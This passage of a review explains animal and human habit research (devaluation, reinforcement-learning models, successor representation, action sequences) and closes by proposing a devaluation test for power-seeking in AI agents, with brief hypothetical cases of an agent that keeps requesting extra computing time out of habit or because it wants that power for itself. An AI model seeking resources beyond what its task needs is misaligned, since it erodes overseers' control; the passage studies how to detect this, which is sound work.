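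Watson and colleagues reply that many drivers will recognise the experience of setting off to visit a friend at the weekend and finding themselves driving to work. It is hard to think of a goal this serves, and drivers are usually annoyed when they notice. A defender of hidden goals could say that the driver got confused and briefly pursued the wrong goal. Watson and colleagues answer that something, probably the familiar road, must still have prompted the wrong choice. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the road triggered the movements directly, because the road might instead have reminded the driver of the office, and so of the usual way there.

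Each side can explain away inconvenient results too easily. If people stop working for a devalued reward, a believer in masked habits can say that deliberate control suppressed the habit. If they continue, a believer in hidden goals can propose another goal. An experiment is useful when it tests a prediction that could fail. If habits are masked, hurried people should make their old responses more often after more training, and Hardwick and colleagues found this. If hidden goals explain why people continue, they should stop when the outcome becomes bad for every likely purpose, and the experiments with spoiled drinks and lost money broadly support this.

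These findings are compatible. Long practice can leave people with fast responses that they have to suppress, while most of the persistence in unhurried snack experiments may come from people who still want something from the action. The evidence for these fast responses comes mostly from tests in which the correct response changed, so it is weaker evidence that people will keep doing something when they no longer want any of its results.

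### A checklist for claims of habit

These questions help in judging whether an experiment has found a habit:

1. Did each person stop wanting the outcome? A lower average rating can hide people who still wanted it. A reacquisition test for each person is a better check.
2. Could the outcome have served another purpose? People might save it, enjoy it as a comfort or treat it as a score. It helps if the researchers turned the outcome into a loss or made people consume it immediately.
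3. Did people know which action earned which outcome, and remember the instructions, at the time of the test? Researchers should check this for everyone and report how many people they excluded.
4. Did more training cause more persistence? Without a less-trained group, it is hard to tell a habit from confusion or weak devaluation.
5. How often did people respond before devaluation? Someone who rarely responded has little room to show a drop.
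6. Which part of the extinction test did the researchers analyse? Unrewarded responding fades anyway, so a long test can hide an early difference. Watson and colleagues recommend showing how responding changes over time.
7. Is there positive evidence that devaluation had no effect? A Bayes factor or a narrow confidence interval around zero is more convincing than a non-significant difference.
8. How much time did people have to respond? If they had plenty, a successful devaluation test shows that they could control the action, but they may still have had a habit that would appear when they were hurried.

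## Explaining persistence by stored values

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it would refuse may be relying on an outdated estimate of what pressing is worth. This explanation comes from reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of how an agent can use rewards to learn which actions to take. *Model-free learning* stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each result, without recording what the action leads to. *Model-based planning* calculates an action's value from its predicted consequences when the agent is choosing what to do. Researchers often model habits as model-free learning and goal-directed action as model-based planning.

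### One lever, two calculations

Suppose that each press produces a pellet and that a pellet is worth 1. After every press, a model-free learner updates Q, its stored value for pressing:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward from the latest press, and α is the learning rate, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far each result moves Q. If Q starts at 0 and α is 0.1, the first pellet raises Q to 0.1 and the second raises it to 0.19. After 50 pellets Q is above 0.99, which we can round to 1.

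The experimenter now feeds the rat pellets in another cage and makes it ill, so that a pellet is worth −1. A planner calculates the value of pressing from the value of the pellet it produces, so it values pressing at −1 before it touches the lever again. The model-free learner's Q for pressing is still 1, because only a press can change it.

In the extinction test r is 0, so each press reduces Q by a tenth of its current value, from 1 to about 0.48 after seven presses. A control rat's Q would fall just as far, so the two rats would press equally often, which is devaluation insensitivity. If α were 0, as in an AI system whose weights stay fixed during use, Q would stay at 1 however many times the rat pressed.

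If the dispenser were on, each press would deliver a pellet worth −1, and after seven presses Q would be slightly below zero. A model-free learner can therefore stop working for a devalued food quite quickly, but only if pressing still delivers the food.

### What stored values leave unexplained

After ten pellets Q is only about 0.65, so a rat with this little training should press less eagerly than a well-trained one, but the illness still does not change Q. Model-free learning alone therefore predicts that rats will be insensitive to devaluation after any amount of training. Adams's less-trained rats did respond to devaluation, so something other than a stored value must have influenced them, and its influence must have weakened with practice.

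Pauli, Cockburn and colleagues (2018) explain in *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world* that model-free learning is also hard to reconcile with the contingency tests. When free food arrives while a rat is grooming, the stored value of grooming should rise until pressing loses its advantage. In omission training, presses go unrewarded, so the value of pressing should soon fall. Habits are supposed to survive both changes, and the overtrained mice in Manusky and colleagues' study did keep pressing in the omission test.

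Pauli and colleagues discuss two possible changes to the stored-value explanation. In the first, the learning rate falls when the contingency stays the same for a long time, so a well-established value changes slowly. The second adds learning from repetition alone, regardless of reward. However, even heavily trained rats quickly press the lever less once it delivers the devalued food. If the learning rate had fallen, the stored value would change too slowly to produce that drop, so planning would have to take over at that point.

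### Control by the more certain system

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) gave an influential answer to the problem of early sensitivity, proposing that the brain runs both systems in parallel and uses whichever one's prediction is more certain. It treats the model-free system and the planner as rational ways of predicting reward that make different kinds of error.

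In their model, each system keeps a range of possible values for an action instead of a single number. When the systems disagree, the animal uses the estimate with the narrower range, or smaller variance. Uncertainty here means not knowing the true value, which is different from the reward being random. A rat that has learned that a lever delivers a reward on exactly half of all presses can be certain that the value of pressing is 0.5.

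The simulated rat had to press a lever and then enter the food tray. This extra step slows a model-free learner because pressing produces no food by itself. The learner can only adjust its value for pressing towards its stored value for entering the tray, which starts at 0. With the simple update rule and a learning rate of 0.1, ten rewarded trials raise the value of entering the tray to 0.65, but the value of pressing to only 0.26. A planner avoids this delay because, once it finds food in the tray, it can use that information to value every action that leads there. Its value estimates are therefore more certain early in training.

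Looking ahead is demanding for the planner, and Daw and colleagues assume that each step of the search adds some error that further training does not remove. Retrieving a stored value avoids this error. Both systems also give less weight to old experience, in case the world has changed, so their estimates always remain somewhat uncertain.

In simulations of up to 100 rewarded trials, these assumptions reproduced the overtraining effect. The planner controlled pressing at first, but the stored value eventually became more certain, and devaluation then had no effect. The planner kept control of tray entry because the tray is only one step from the food, which left less searching to do.

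The planner also stayed in control of pressing when the simulated rat had two actions that earned different foods. This spread the rat's experience across more possibilities, which hurt the slower, model-free learner more. The simulation matches Colwill and Rescorla's result with real rats.

The evidence about the food tray is weaker. The prediction fits the mice that kept pressing after long training but whose tray checking still varied with the reward's value. But in the rat experiment that Daw and colleagues used, the effect on tray entries was significant only when they combined the ordinary rats with two groups with brain damage.

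Because the planner keeps learning in the background, this model can also explain why overtrained mice became sensitive to devaluation when Manusky and colleagues suppressed part of the striatum. Daw and colleagues also predict that unexpected changes in a task favour the planner, because little of the animal's past experience is then relevant. This might explain why a single session with a different pellet made a habit goal-directed again in Bouton's laboratory. It is less clear why a new pellet in the home cage had the same effect, since it gave the rat no information about the lever.

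The theory explains incentive learning less easily. Daw and colleagues suggest that tasting the devalued food again makes the planner's estimates more certain and so helps the planner gain control. If so, an animal without a working model-free system should not need the taste. But Balleine and Dickinson's rats needed it after only one training session, when the planner should already have been in control. This result fits more easily with the older explanation that the rats had not yet discovered that the sugar disgusted them.

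The simulated task also has no equivalent of a ratio or interval schedule, because each trial consists of a few separate choices. So the simulations cannot explain why rats form habits more readily on interval schedules than on ratio schedules.

### Control by the cost of delay

A rat in a T-shaped maze often pauses at the junction and looks both ways before choosing, but it does this less after long practice. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, take this as a sign that planning is slow and that animals learn when to skip it. In their model, an animal plans only if it expects to gain more from planning than it would lose by waiting.

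Planning has something to gain only if it might change the animal's choice. Suppose a rat's stored values leave it unsure whether pressing is worth 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability, and it knows that resting is worth 0.3. Pressing is worth 0.5 on average, so without planning the rat would press. If the true value is 0.9, planning changes nothing. If it is 0.1, planning lets the rat rest instead and gain 0.2. The expected gain is therefore:

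0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

While the rat plans, it gives up the reward it could have earned in that time. If it usually earns 0.02 a second and planning takes two seconds, it gives up 0.04. This is less than 0.1, so the rat should plan.

After long training, the rat might have narrowed its estimate of the value of pressing to between 0.9 and 1. Pressing is better than resting at every value in that range, so planning has no expected gain and the rat presses at once. This is how the model explains overtraining.

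Devaluation does not restart the planning, because the rat uses its stored values to estimate what it would gain by planning, and the illness has not changed those values. An overtrained rat may know that the pellets are now disgusting, but it has no reason to use that knowledge.

Keramati and colleagues also predict that behaviour will remain sensitive to devaluation when two actions have equal values. If the rat cannot tell which action is better, a small correction to either value could change its choice. Planning can therefore remain worthwhile even after extensive training, as long as the rat is still somewhat uncertain.

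The time-cost model explains Colwill and Rescorla's result differently from Daw and colleagues' uncertainty model, and an experiment could compare the two. Suppose one action earned a much better food than the other. Under the time-cost model, overtrained rats should stop planning, because the better choice would be obvious. Under the uncertainty model, the rats' experience would still be divided between two actions, which would help keep the planner in control.

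The models also differ in how the rate of reward affects planning. If the rat in the example earned 0.1 a second instead of 0.02, it would lose 0.2 in reward by planning for two seconds, and it should not plan even early in training. In the uncertainty model, a higher rate of reward does not by itself make planning less likely.

For simplicity, Keramati and colleagues assume that planning reveals an action's exact value. They accept that this can fail, for example when an animal has not yet learned that a rule has been reversed. It would also fail for a rat that has not discovered its new aversion to a food, because the rat could plan carefully and still press for that food.

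Experiments with people support the idea that planning takes effort. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes a game in which players choose between two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other ship's planet 30%. On the planet, the player chooses an alien, which may give a reward.

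A model-free learner and a planner respond differently when a ship flies to its less usual planet and the player wins. The model-free learner becomes more likely to choose the same ship again, because that choice was rewarded. The planner becomes more likely to choose the other ship, which usually goes to the planet where the reward was. People's choices show a mixture of the two patterns. When players also had to hold numbers in memory, they relied strongly on the model-free strategy and showed almost no sign of planning.

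Both arbitration models are consistent with this, since a distraction could make planning less accurate as well as more demanding. The game is also a poor test of whether people plan more when planning earns them more, because Kool and colleagues report simulations in which planners earned no more than model-free learners.

### Storing what comes next

An agent can respond to devaluation without planning if it stores predictions about where its actions lead instead of their values. In *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of this approach, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues describe the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For each situation, it records how often the agent expects to visit every other situation afterwards, with less weight on visits further in the future. The agent stores the reward in each situation separately. To value a situation, it multiplies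 each expected number of visits by the reward there and adds up the results:

value = sum of (expected visits × reward)

Imagine a rat with two levers. The left lever opens a white room, from which a passage leads to a pellet feeder. The right lever opens a black room, from which another passage leads to a sugar feeder. Pellets are worth 1 and sugar is worth 0.5. If we ignore the lower weight on later visits, the rat's stored prediction for the left lever is one visit to the pellet feeder and none to the sugar feeder. The value of pressing it is:

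1 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 1

The value of the right lever is 0.5, so the rat presses the left one. If illness lowers the value of pellets to −1, the same sum gives −1 for the left lever, and the rat switches to the right. The rat passes the devaluation test without imagining the rooms or passages one after another.

Now suppose the pellets are still good, but the experimenter swaps the passages so that the white room leads to the sugar and the black room to the pellets. The experimenter puts the rat directly into each room so it can learn the new routes, then returns it to the levers.

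A planner can work out that the right lever opens the black room and that the black room now leads to pellets, so it presses the right lever. A rat using the successor representation has updated its predictions for the two rooms but not for the levers, because it has not travelled from a lever to a feeder since the change. It still predicts that the left lever leads to pellets, so it presses the left lever.

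The three methods therefore make different choices:

| Method | What the rat stores | Choice after the pellets lose value | Choice after the passages change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free learning | A value for each lever | Left (wrong) | Left (wrong) |
| Successor representation | Expected visits, and the reward in each place | Right (correct) | Left (wrong) |
| Model-based planning | Each step of the route, and the reward in each place | Right (correct) | Right (correct) |

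A devaluation test corresponds to the third column alone, which does not distinguish the successor representation from planning.

### Changed rewards and changed routes

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, compared how people responded to the two kinds of change. In their first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games, each with two sequences of three pictures to learn. One sequence ended in a larger reward than the other. The researchers then showed them only the later pictures. In some games the two final rewards had been swapped. In others the rewards were the same, but each middle picture now led to the other sequence's ending.

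Either change made the other starting picture the better choice. People had to work this out, because they did not see the starting pictures again until the researchers asked which one they preferred.

Participants changed their preferences more when the rewards had moved than when the routes had. A pure planner should have adjusted equally well to both changes, and a pure model-free learner should have adjusted to neither. But participants adjusted somewhat to the new routes, which the successor representation alone cannot explain. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine it with some planning. Participants also took longer to answer after the routes changed, as we would expect if they were planning more on those trials.

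A simpler explanation is that people plan, but learn about new rewards more readily than new routes. The second experiment tested this by having people choose routes through the rooms of a castle. In one condition, a large reward appeared in a room they previously had little reason to enter. Only a reward had changed, but the successor representation should still fail, because it multiplies the new reward by an expected number of visits close to zero.

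Among the 88 people in the analysis, fewer changed their first choice in this condition than after an ordinary change in reward. Results in this condition did not differ significantly from those after a change of route, so people's difficulty did not seem to come from learning about routes in particular.

A larger study did not replicate that part of the result. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, tested 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers, in a virtual bar or apartment. The first analysis covered 130 low-risk drinkers looking for cash in the apartment. They adapted well when rewards changed, but when the routes changed they switched paths no more than in a control condition where switching was unnecessary. However, they adapted to a reward in a rarely visited place as well as to other changes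 in reward, which the standard successor representation does not predict.

Musial and colleagues consider two explanations. People might plan but be slow to learn new routes, which the castle experiment seemed to have ruled out. Or they might store predictions based on wandering at random, so that every reachable place has an expected number of visits well above zero. The researchers favour the second explanation, with some model-free learning added, because it fitted the choices somewhat better. People also responded faster after a change of route than after a change in reward, which is hard to explain if they were planning. Momennejad and colleagues found the opposite in their picture experiment.

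Musial and colleagues developed the random-wandering explanation after seeing the results, and they acknowledge that the data cannot settle the question. Still, both studies found that people adapt better to changed rewards than to changed routes. Neither a standard planner, a model-free learner, nor a simple mixture of the two would show this difference.

### What passing a devaluation test does not prove

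If an animal presses less after devaluation, a stored value for pressing cannot be the only thing controlling its behaviour. The animal could adjust without planning, by combining the food's new value with an old prediction of what pressing leads to. Its action would still count as goal-directed, even though that prediction might be out of date.

Musial and colleagues note that the successor representation can also look like goal-directed control in contingency degradation experiments and in two-stage tasks like the spaceship game. To detect it, an experimenter has to change a later part of the route and test the animal before it travels the whole route again.

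An animal that passes the test may still have a habit. In the model by Daw and colleagues, the model-free system keeps learning while the planner is in control, and it can take over after more training. A test early in training could miss a stored value that later controls the behaviour.

An AI agent that requests extra computing time could pass a devaluation test for the same reason. Suppose it has learned that a request gives it a second machine, which helps it finish the job. If finishing the job loses its value, the agent might stop making requests. But if the job can no longer run on the second machine, an agent with an outdated prediction that requests help finish the job might keep making them, even if it has already learned about the change while working on that machine.

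## Explaining persistence by repetition, action sequences and simpler policies

A stored value, even an outdated one, is an estimate of how much reward an action brings. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* argues that this makes model-free learning a poor model of habit, because past rewards drive all of the learning, while a habit should not depend on outcomes. Other explanations don't use a separate value for pressing the lever. A rat might press it because it has done so often before, because pressing has become one step in a longer routine, or because the rat follows a simple rule that takes effort to break.

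### Repetition without reward

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, built a model in which performing an action strengthens the habit of performing it, whatever happens next. After each choice, the model updates H, the habit strength of the chosen action in that situation:

H ← H + α(1 − H)

If H starts at 0 and the learning rate α is 0.05, H is about 0.64 after 20 repetitions and 0.99 after 100. Actions the animal did not choose lose 5% of their strength each time.

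The rule is like the one for a stored value but leaves out the reward r. When illness makes the pellets disgusting, H stays the same, just as a stored value would. In the extinction test, however, each unrewarded press lowers a stored value but raises H. The habit weakens only when the rat does something else in the same situation. If the rat did other things 20 times in a row, H would fall from 0.99 to about 0.36.

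If an AI agent kept requesting computing time in this way, perhaps because it was copying earlier steps in its own transcript, refusing the requests might not stop them. The agent would need practice at starting jobs without asking.

A rat with only this habit system would have no reason to start pressing and no way to stop, so the model also has a goal-directed system that learns from reward. The habit system learns from every choice, including those the goal-directed system makes, so a rat that repeatedly presses because it wants pellets will also form a habit of pressing.

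Both systems influence each choice, and the balance moves towards habit as habits strengthen. Suppose, with invented weights, that goal-directed control counts for 70% after 20 presses and 30% after 100. If a pellet is now worth −1 and resting has no pull either way, the pull towards pressing is:

- after 20 presses: 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 0.64 = −0.51
- after 100 presses: 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.39

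After devaluation, the overtrained rat keeps pressing, unlike the rat with less training, which rests, even though the goal-directed system correctly favors resting in both. The published simulations also became insensitive to devaluation after long training.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig also simulated omission training, using a task that Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues later reused and described in detail in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2023). At first, pressing the lever gave a reward of 1 on half of trials, and doing something else ("leisure") always gave 0.1. Then pressing stopped giving any reward, and leisure gave an extra 1 on half of trials. Leisure now gave 0.6 on average, more than the 0.5 that pressing had given before. The longer the first phase had lasted, the longer the model kept pressing.

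*Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, describes a simulation in which a habit system and a goal-directed system come to favour different actions. Action A paid off half the time and action B never did, until their payoffs were swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed system soon favoured B, but the habit system went on favouring A until the model had chosen B consistently for some time.

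### Evidence for a habit of repeating

People and other animals often repeat their earlier choices whether or not those choices were rewarded, which is called *perseveration*. Rats do this in a task with two options whose chances of reward change gradually from trial to trial. Stored values don't explain perseveration, because a learner that tracks only rewards would not favor an option just because it chose that option last time.

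Brain studies offer some indirect support. According to Miller and colleagues, habits and goal-directed actions depend on clearly different circuits, but model-based and model-free learning largely share circuits, which overlap mostly with those for goal-directed action. This would make sense if stored values were part of goal-directed control and habits were a separate process.

Moskovitz and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of dopamine, a brain chemical that many researchers think signals unexpected rewards. The study found that dopamine activity in the rear part of the striatum instead reflected how unexpected the animal's action was. The repetition rule needs such a signal, since 1 − H is larger when the chosen action is less habitual.

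The theory's main weakness is that repetition does not reliably predict when habits form. Bouton's rats formed a habit with a reliable tone but not with an unreliable one, although both groups made the same number of rewarded presses. Repetition also does not clearly explain why an unexpected pellet in the home cage should make a habit goal-directed again, since the pellet does not change how often the rat has pressed the lever. The model could explain this only if surprise shifted the balance between the two systems.

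*Habits without values* reports that its model reproduces the effect of reward schedules on how quickly habits form. But a simulation can only show that a mechanism could produce a result, as the psychologist Wendy Wood points out in The Brown Daily Herald's *study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019).

### Sequences that run without checking

Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, propose that a goal still starts a habit but does not control each step. When actions repeatedly occur in the same order, the animal joins them into a sequence and learns how often the whole sequence leads to reward. It can then choose a sequence without planning each step. Once the sequence is running, the result of one step does not affect which comes next.

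Performing actions as a sequence saves time but causes a distinctive kind of mistake. Someone who means to take off only their shoes may take off their socks as well, because the two actions usually go together. Dezfouli and colleagues also mention a monkey that had learned to press several buttons in order for a reward. It finished the sequence even when the reward arrived partway through.

The action-sequence theory explains insensitivity to devaluation by the food's position in the sequence. A rat in a Skinner box presses the lever, goes to the tray, eats, and returns to the lever. After long training, going to the tray and then pressing may become a single unit, with the food in the middle. The rat values this unit by its past connection with reward, without considering the steps within it. Making the food disgusting therefore does not change the unit's value, and the rat keeps pressing.

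Devaluation should fail to change the rat's behavior only when the outcome falls inside an action sequence. If the food comes after the last step, the rat should consider its new value when deciding whether to start. If the rat instead relied on a stored value for each action, it would be insensitive to devaluation in both cases.

The theory also explains why Colwill and Rescorla's rats, which had two actions, remained goal-directed. A rat that sometimes presses a lever and sometimes pulls a chain after eating has no fixed order of actions to learn as a sequence. Unlike the models based on uncertainty and the demands of planning, this explanation does not depend on how sure the rat is of each action's value.

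### Evidence from slot machines and a long extinction test

Dezfouli and colleagues looked for action sequences in a game similar to the one with spaceships. Fifteen people each played 270 rounds. A player first made a choice that usually led to one slot machine but led to the other on about 30% of rounds. The player then chose one of the machine's two arms. Which arm was better on one machine did not depend on which was better on the other.

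After a round that paid off, players who repeated their first choice also tended to choose the same arm again, even if they had arrived at the other machine. Players who changed their first choice did not show this tendency. A general liking for the arm that had just paid would have affected both groups, so the players seem to have chosen the two steps together.

Players were also more likely to repeat their first choice after a win, whichever machine that choice had led to. Researchers usually treat this as a sign of model-free learning, but people repeating a successful sequence of actions would do the same.

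Dezfouli and colleagues predicted that rats would return to goal-directed control during a long extinction test, because the time saved by an action sequence is worth less when there is no food to earn. They trained 20 rats to press a lever for sugar solution, mostly on interval schedules, until each rat had earned about 450 rewards. Half of the rats then became ill after drinking the sugar on three separate days, and the other half received harmless injections.

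In the first five minutes of the extinction test, the two groups pressed about equally often (p = 0.91). In the last five minutes, the rats with the aversion pressed less (p = 0.016). The control rats had not been ill, unlike the unpaired rats in older experiments. But a difference caused by lingering illness should have appeared from the start.

The result fits the idea that the sequence broke up when it stopped producing food, but Dezfouli and colleagues accept that there are other explanations. The absence of food may have acted like a change of context, or made the rats less sure that their past experience still applied. Bouton's renewal experiment also challenges the theory, because his overtrained rats pressed habitually again when returned to their original box. If extinction had broken up their sequence, the break must have applied only in the box where extinction took place.

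Sequences and habits seem to depend on the same part of the brain. Cells in part of the striatum become active at the start and end of a practised sequence, and this pattern fades when the reward stops. Silencing the region can disrupt both learned sequences and habits. But practised sequences need not be habits, and a peer reviewer of *Action-sequence learning, habits and automaticity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* objected to treating the two as equivalent. A pianist may play a memorised piece without thinking about each note and still decide not to play it for an audience that dislikes it.

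### The cost of departing from a simple rule

Moskovitz and colleagues ask how an agent can use what it has learned in new situations, and answer that it should keep its behaviour simple. They borrow the principle of *minimum description length*, which favours the explanation that takes the least information to state, counting both a general rule and any exceptions to it. For example, "Drive to the office on weekdays, but to the dentist on 3 May" is shorter than a separate instruction for every day of the year, but a rule with hundreds of exceptions may not be.

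They apply this principle to an agent's *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent has a simple default policy and a more flexible control policy that makes the final choice. Training tries to maximise:

reward − λ × (length of the default policy + length of the departures from it)

The number λ sets how much simplicity matters compared with reward. The default policy learns to imitate the control policy, but noise in its connections makes details hard to store. Actions the agent performs often therefore become part of the default, and changing them later brings a penalty for departing from it.

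We can measure a departure from the default policy in bits, the standard unit of information. If the default probability of resting is p, always resting is a departure of log₂(1/p) bits. In the omission task, resting yields an average reward of 0.6 and pressing yields none. Suppose we subtract 0.1 from the reward for each bit. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to its default probability multiplied by 2^(reward/0.1), a factor of 64 for resting and 1 for pressing.

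| Default chance of pressing | Cost of always resting | Best chance of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit, or 0.10 in reward | 1.5% |
| 99% | 6.6 bits, or 0.66 in reward | 61% |

With the second default, the penalty for always resting would exceed the reward of 0.6, so the agent does better to press most of the time. This changes only as the default policy adjusts to the new behaviour.

Moskovitz and colleagues trained the simulated agent for between 100 and 2,000 trials while pressing still earned a reward, then gave it 750 trials of omission or of what they called contingency degradation. The longer the first phase, the less readily the agent gave up pressing. Removing the default policy weakened this effect, much as damage to part of the striatum partly protects rats from the effects of overtraining.

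Their "degradation" was closer to extinction than to Hammond's procedure. Pressing no longer earned a reward, leisure still earned 0.1, and no free rewards replaced the lost ones. The simulation therefore does not show what the agent would do if rewards still followed pressing but pressing did not make them more likely.

### A habit that leaves out the goal

Another simulation shows more clearly why a habit might not depend on the goal. An agent had to find its way through four connected rooms to a target, which was in the top left corner on 90% of runs and in the bottom right corner on the rest. The agent received the target's location on every run. After 30,000 runs, it could reach either corner. With the control policy disabled, the agent went to the top left regardless of the location it was given.

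Both policies had received the same information, but the default ignored the target's location because using it would have made the policy more complex, and ignoring it gave the right answer nine times out of ten. The compression account therefore explains why a habit leaves out the goal, which the repetition model only assumes.

There is also some evidence that simplicity helps agents learn. In related tests, those trained with the penalty on complexity learned new targets faster than those trained without it. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that this seems at odds with how slowly overtrained agents stop pressing, but they argue that relying on past experience helps on average, even if an experimenter can design a task where it does not.

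The theory's weakest point as an explanation of devaluation is that it was presented without a simulation of devaluation. The model's control policy learns about the lever from the rewards that follow its choices, so an illness experienced away from the lever would not change the policy unless the agent also received information about the food's new value. With that information, the agent should be more willing to override its default when the outcome becomes much worse, because the reward at stake would outweigh the penalty for departing from the default. The theory is also hard to characterize because, depending on its settings, the model can behave like a planner with something like model-free learning in its default, or mix planning and model-free learning throughout.

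In Bouton's experiments, a habit trained in one box did not carry over to a new box. This is another difficulty for explaining habits as simpler policies. A rat that has always trained in one box has no need to record which box it is in, so the simplest default would be to press any similar lever anywhere.

Many reinforcement learning systems use a similar penalty for departing from a reference policy, but an artificial agent might behave differently from the rats. If its default were to request access at the start of every job, it might do so even in jobs quite unlike those it trained on.

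### Where the predictions differ

The table compares the three accounts. Their authors did not simulate every case, so some entries are inferences from how the models work.

| Situation | Repetition | Action sequences | Simpler policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | Each repetition strengthens the habit, rewarded or not | A habit forms if the steps come in a fixed order | The default absorbs frequent actions, especially simple ones |
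| Devaluation | The action continues if habit outweighs goal-directed control | The action continues if the outcome falls inside the sequence | The action continues if changing it would cost more than it gains |
| Contingency degradation | The action continues until the animal has practised something else | The action continues until the sequence breaks up | The action continues for longer after longer training |
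| Interruption in mid-sequence | The next action depends on the new situation | The remaining steps tend to run anyway | No clear prediction, since the default could include a sequence |
| Change of context | The habit weakens, because H belongs to one situation | No clear prediction | The habit carries over if the default ignores the context |

Recent experiments distinguish these accounts from explanations based on stored values better than they distinguish them from each other. The University of Warwick's *train the brain* (2019), a press release about the repetition model, described experiments with people as the next step. In 2025, *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* reported an experiment of this kind. People tended to repeat their earlier behaviour regardless of reward, and goal-directed control had less influence as they did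 so. Model-free learning does not predict this, but a preference for simple policies might. The paper notes that repeating a sequence can be a good compromise between earning reward and keeping a policy simple.

The results Molinero and colleagues reported in 2025 are a problem for all three accounts. Their students had pressed the same key over and over, which should make pressing persist whether the cause is repetition, a fixed sequence or a simple policy. Yet when pressing began to reduce their winnings, the students cut back just as much on a response they had practised four times as much as the other.

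The repetition model can explain why the extra practice made no difference. With a learning rate of 0.05, H would exceed 0.99 after 100 presses, which take less than two minutes at about one press a second. Both responses would then have been strong habits by the time of the test. But the students cut their pressing by more than half, so goal-directed control must have been much stronger than either habit.

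Wood and Mitchell's 2025 joystick experiment raises the same question about learning rates. Students with 24 training trials were about as prone to old responses as those with 240. With a learning rate of 0.05, H would be about 0.71 after 24 repetitions and almost 1 after 240, so the second group should have been more prone to old responses. With a rate of 0.2, H would be above 0.99 in both groups. Unless researchers measure the learning rate separately, the model can fit either result.

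Silencing part of the striatum restored goal-directed control in Manusky and colleagues' overtrained mice, but this result also fits more than one account. The silencing could have weakened a habit of repeating, broken up an action sequence or removed a default policy.

An experiment that varied when the food arrived would be more informative. Two groups of rats could learn to press a left lever and then a right one, with one group getting food between the presses and the other getting it after both. If the researchers then devalued the food, the sequence account predicts that only the first group would keep pressing. The repetition account predicts no such difference if both groups had practised equally, and the compression account predicts none if the two routines were equally simple.

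## Designing a devaluation test for power-seeking in an artificial agent

When an AI agent starts every data-processing job by requesting extra computing time, the request is an action, the computing time is a form of power, and the finished job is the purpose that the power serves. An experimenter can cancel the job, which makes the purpose worthless while requests still bring computing time. The experimenter can also disconnect the request form, so that requests no longer bring computing time but the job matters as much as before.

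The agent might be requesting computing time to finish the job, because it has come to want computing time for its own sake, or out of habit. The table shows what it should do in each case if it knows about the change. This is an original proposal, not an established test.

| Reason for the request | Job cancelled, form still works | Job still matters, form disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Wants computing time as a means | Stops | Stops using the form |
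| Wants computing time for itself | Continues | Stops using the form |
| Habit | Continues | Continues |

Neither manipulation alone can show why an agent requests computing time. An agent that keeps making requests after the experimenter cancels the job may want computing time for itself or may be acting out of habit. An agent that stops using the request form after the experimenter disconnects it probably has no strong habit of using it, but it could want computing time either for the job or for itself.

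An agent whose goal is still to get computing time should look for another way when the request form stops working. The experimenter can provide a new form that works and count how often the agent switches to it. Without this check, an agent that had stopped acting altogether would seem to have adapted.

The experimenter could instead give the agent the same computing time whether or not it asks, which is contingency degradation in the strict sense. But an agent that wanted as much computing time as possible might keep asking in the hope of getting more, so disconnecting the request form gives a clearer result.

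An agent might also stop requesting computing time after the job is cancelled, but keep using the form after it is disconnected. Its requests then depend on the value of the job, so they are not simply a habit. It may be relying on an outdated prediction that the form brings computing time.

### When a means becomes an end

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) use the word *intrinsification* for the process by which an agent comes to want something for its own sake after first wanting it as a means. Their main example is money. People want it because it buys other things, but many go on to pursue more of it with nothing in particular to buy. They suggest that the brain comes to associate money with the pleasure of buying things, until getting money is itself rewarding. They think an AI agent could similarly come to want a condition that often coincides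 with achieving its goals, though they call this part of their discussion speculative.

A reinforcement learning agent might keep seeking power after it stops being useful because the agent's stored values are out of date. Suppose a finished job is worth 1, and the agent has learned to value computing time at 0.9 because it has so often preceded finished jobs. When the experimenter cancels the jobs, this stored value does not change immediately, so the agent still seeks computing time. If the agent keeps learning, with a learning rate of 0.1, the value falls to about 0.11 after 20 periods of useless computing time. A leftover estimate can therefore look like wanting power for itself. Repeating the test after such experience would help to tell the two apart, but only in an agent that can still learn.

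Hendrycks and colleagues say that an agent's goals can drift in this way only if it keeps adapting after training, which they expect most useful agents to do. But a means could also become an end during training, and freezing the agent's weights afterwards would preserve the change.

The psychologist Gordon Allport described a similar process in people in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them, and he called this independence *functional autonomy*. A man who went to sea to earn a living may still crave the sea after becoming a wealthy banker. A miser who learned thrift when he was poor may keep hoarding when he is rich.

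Allport also mentions rats that kept performing a learned action after eating their fill, and others that kept taking a long path to food after learning a shorter one. A modern psychologist would suspect these rats had habits. The banker is different, because he could satisfy his craving on any ship from any port. If he still woke at four every morning for a watch he no longer kept, that would be a habit.

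Allport came close to this distinction in his reply to a critic. The critic had asked why people do not feel a growing urge to walk or get dressed if practised actions acquire a force of their own. Allport conceded that a perfected, automatic skill usually has no such force. He thought the force came from skills and interests that are still incomplete. A child learning to walk will walk for the sake of it, and a scholar always has more to learn.

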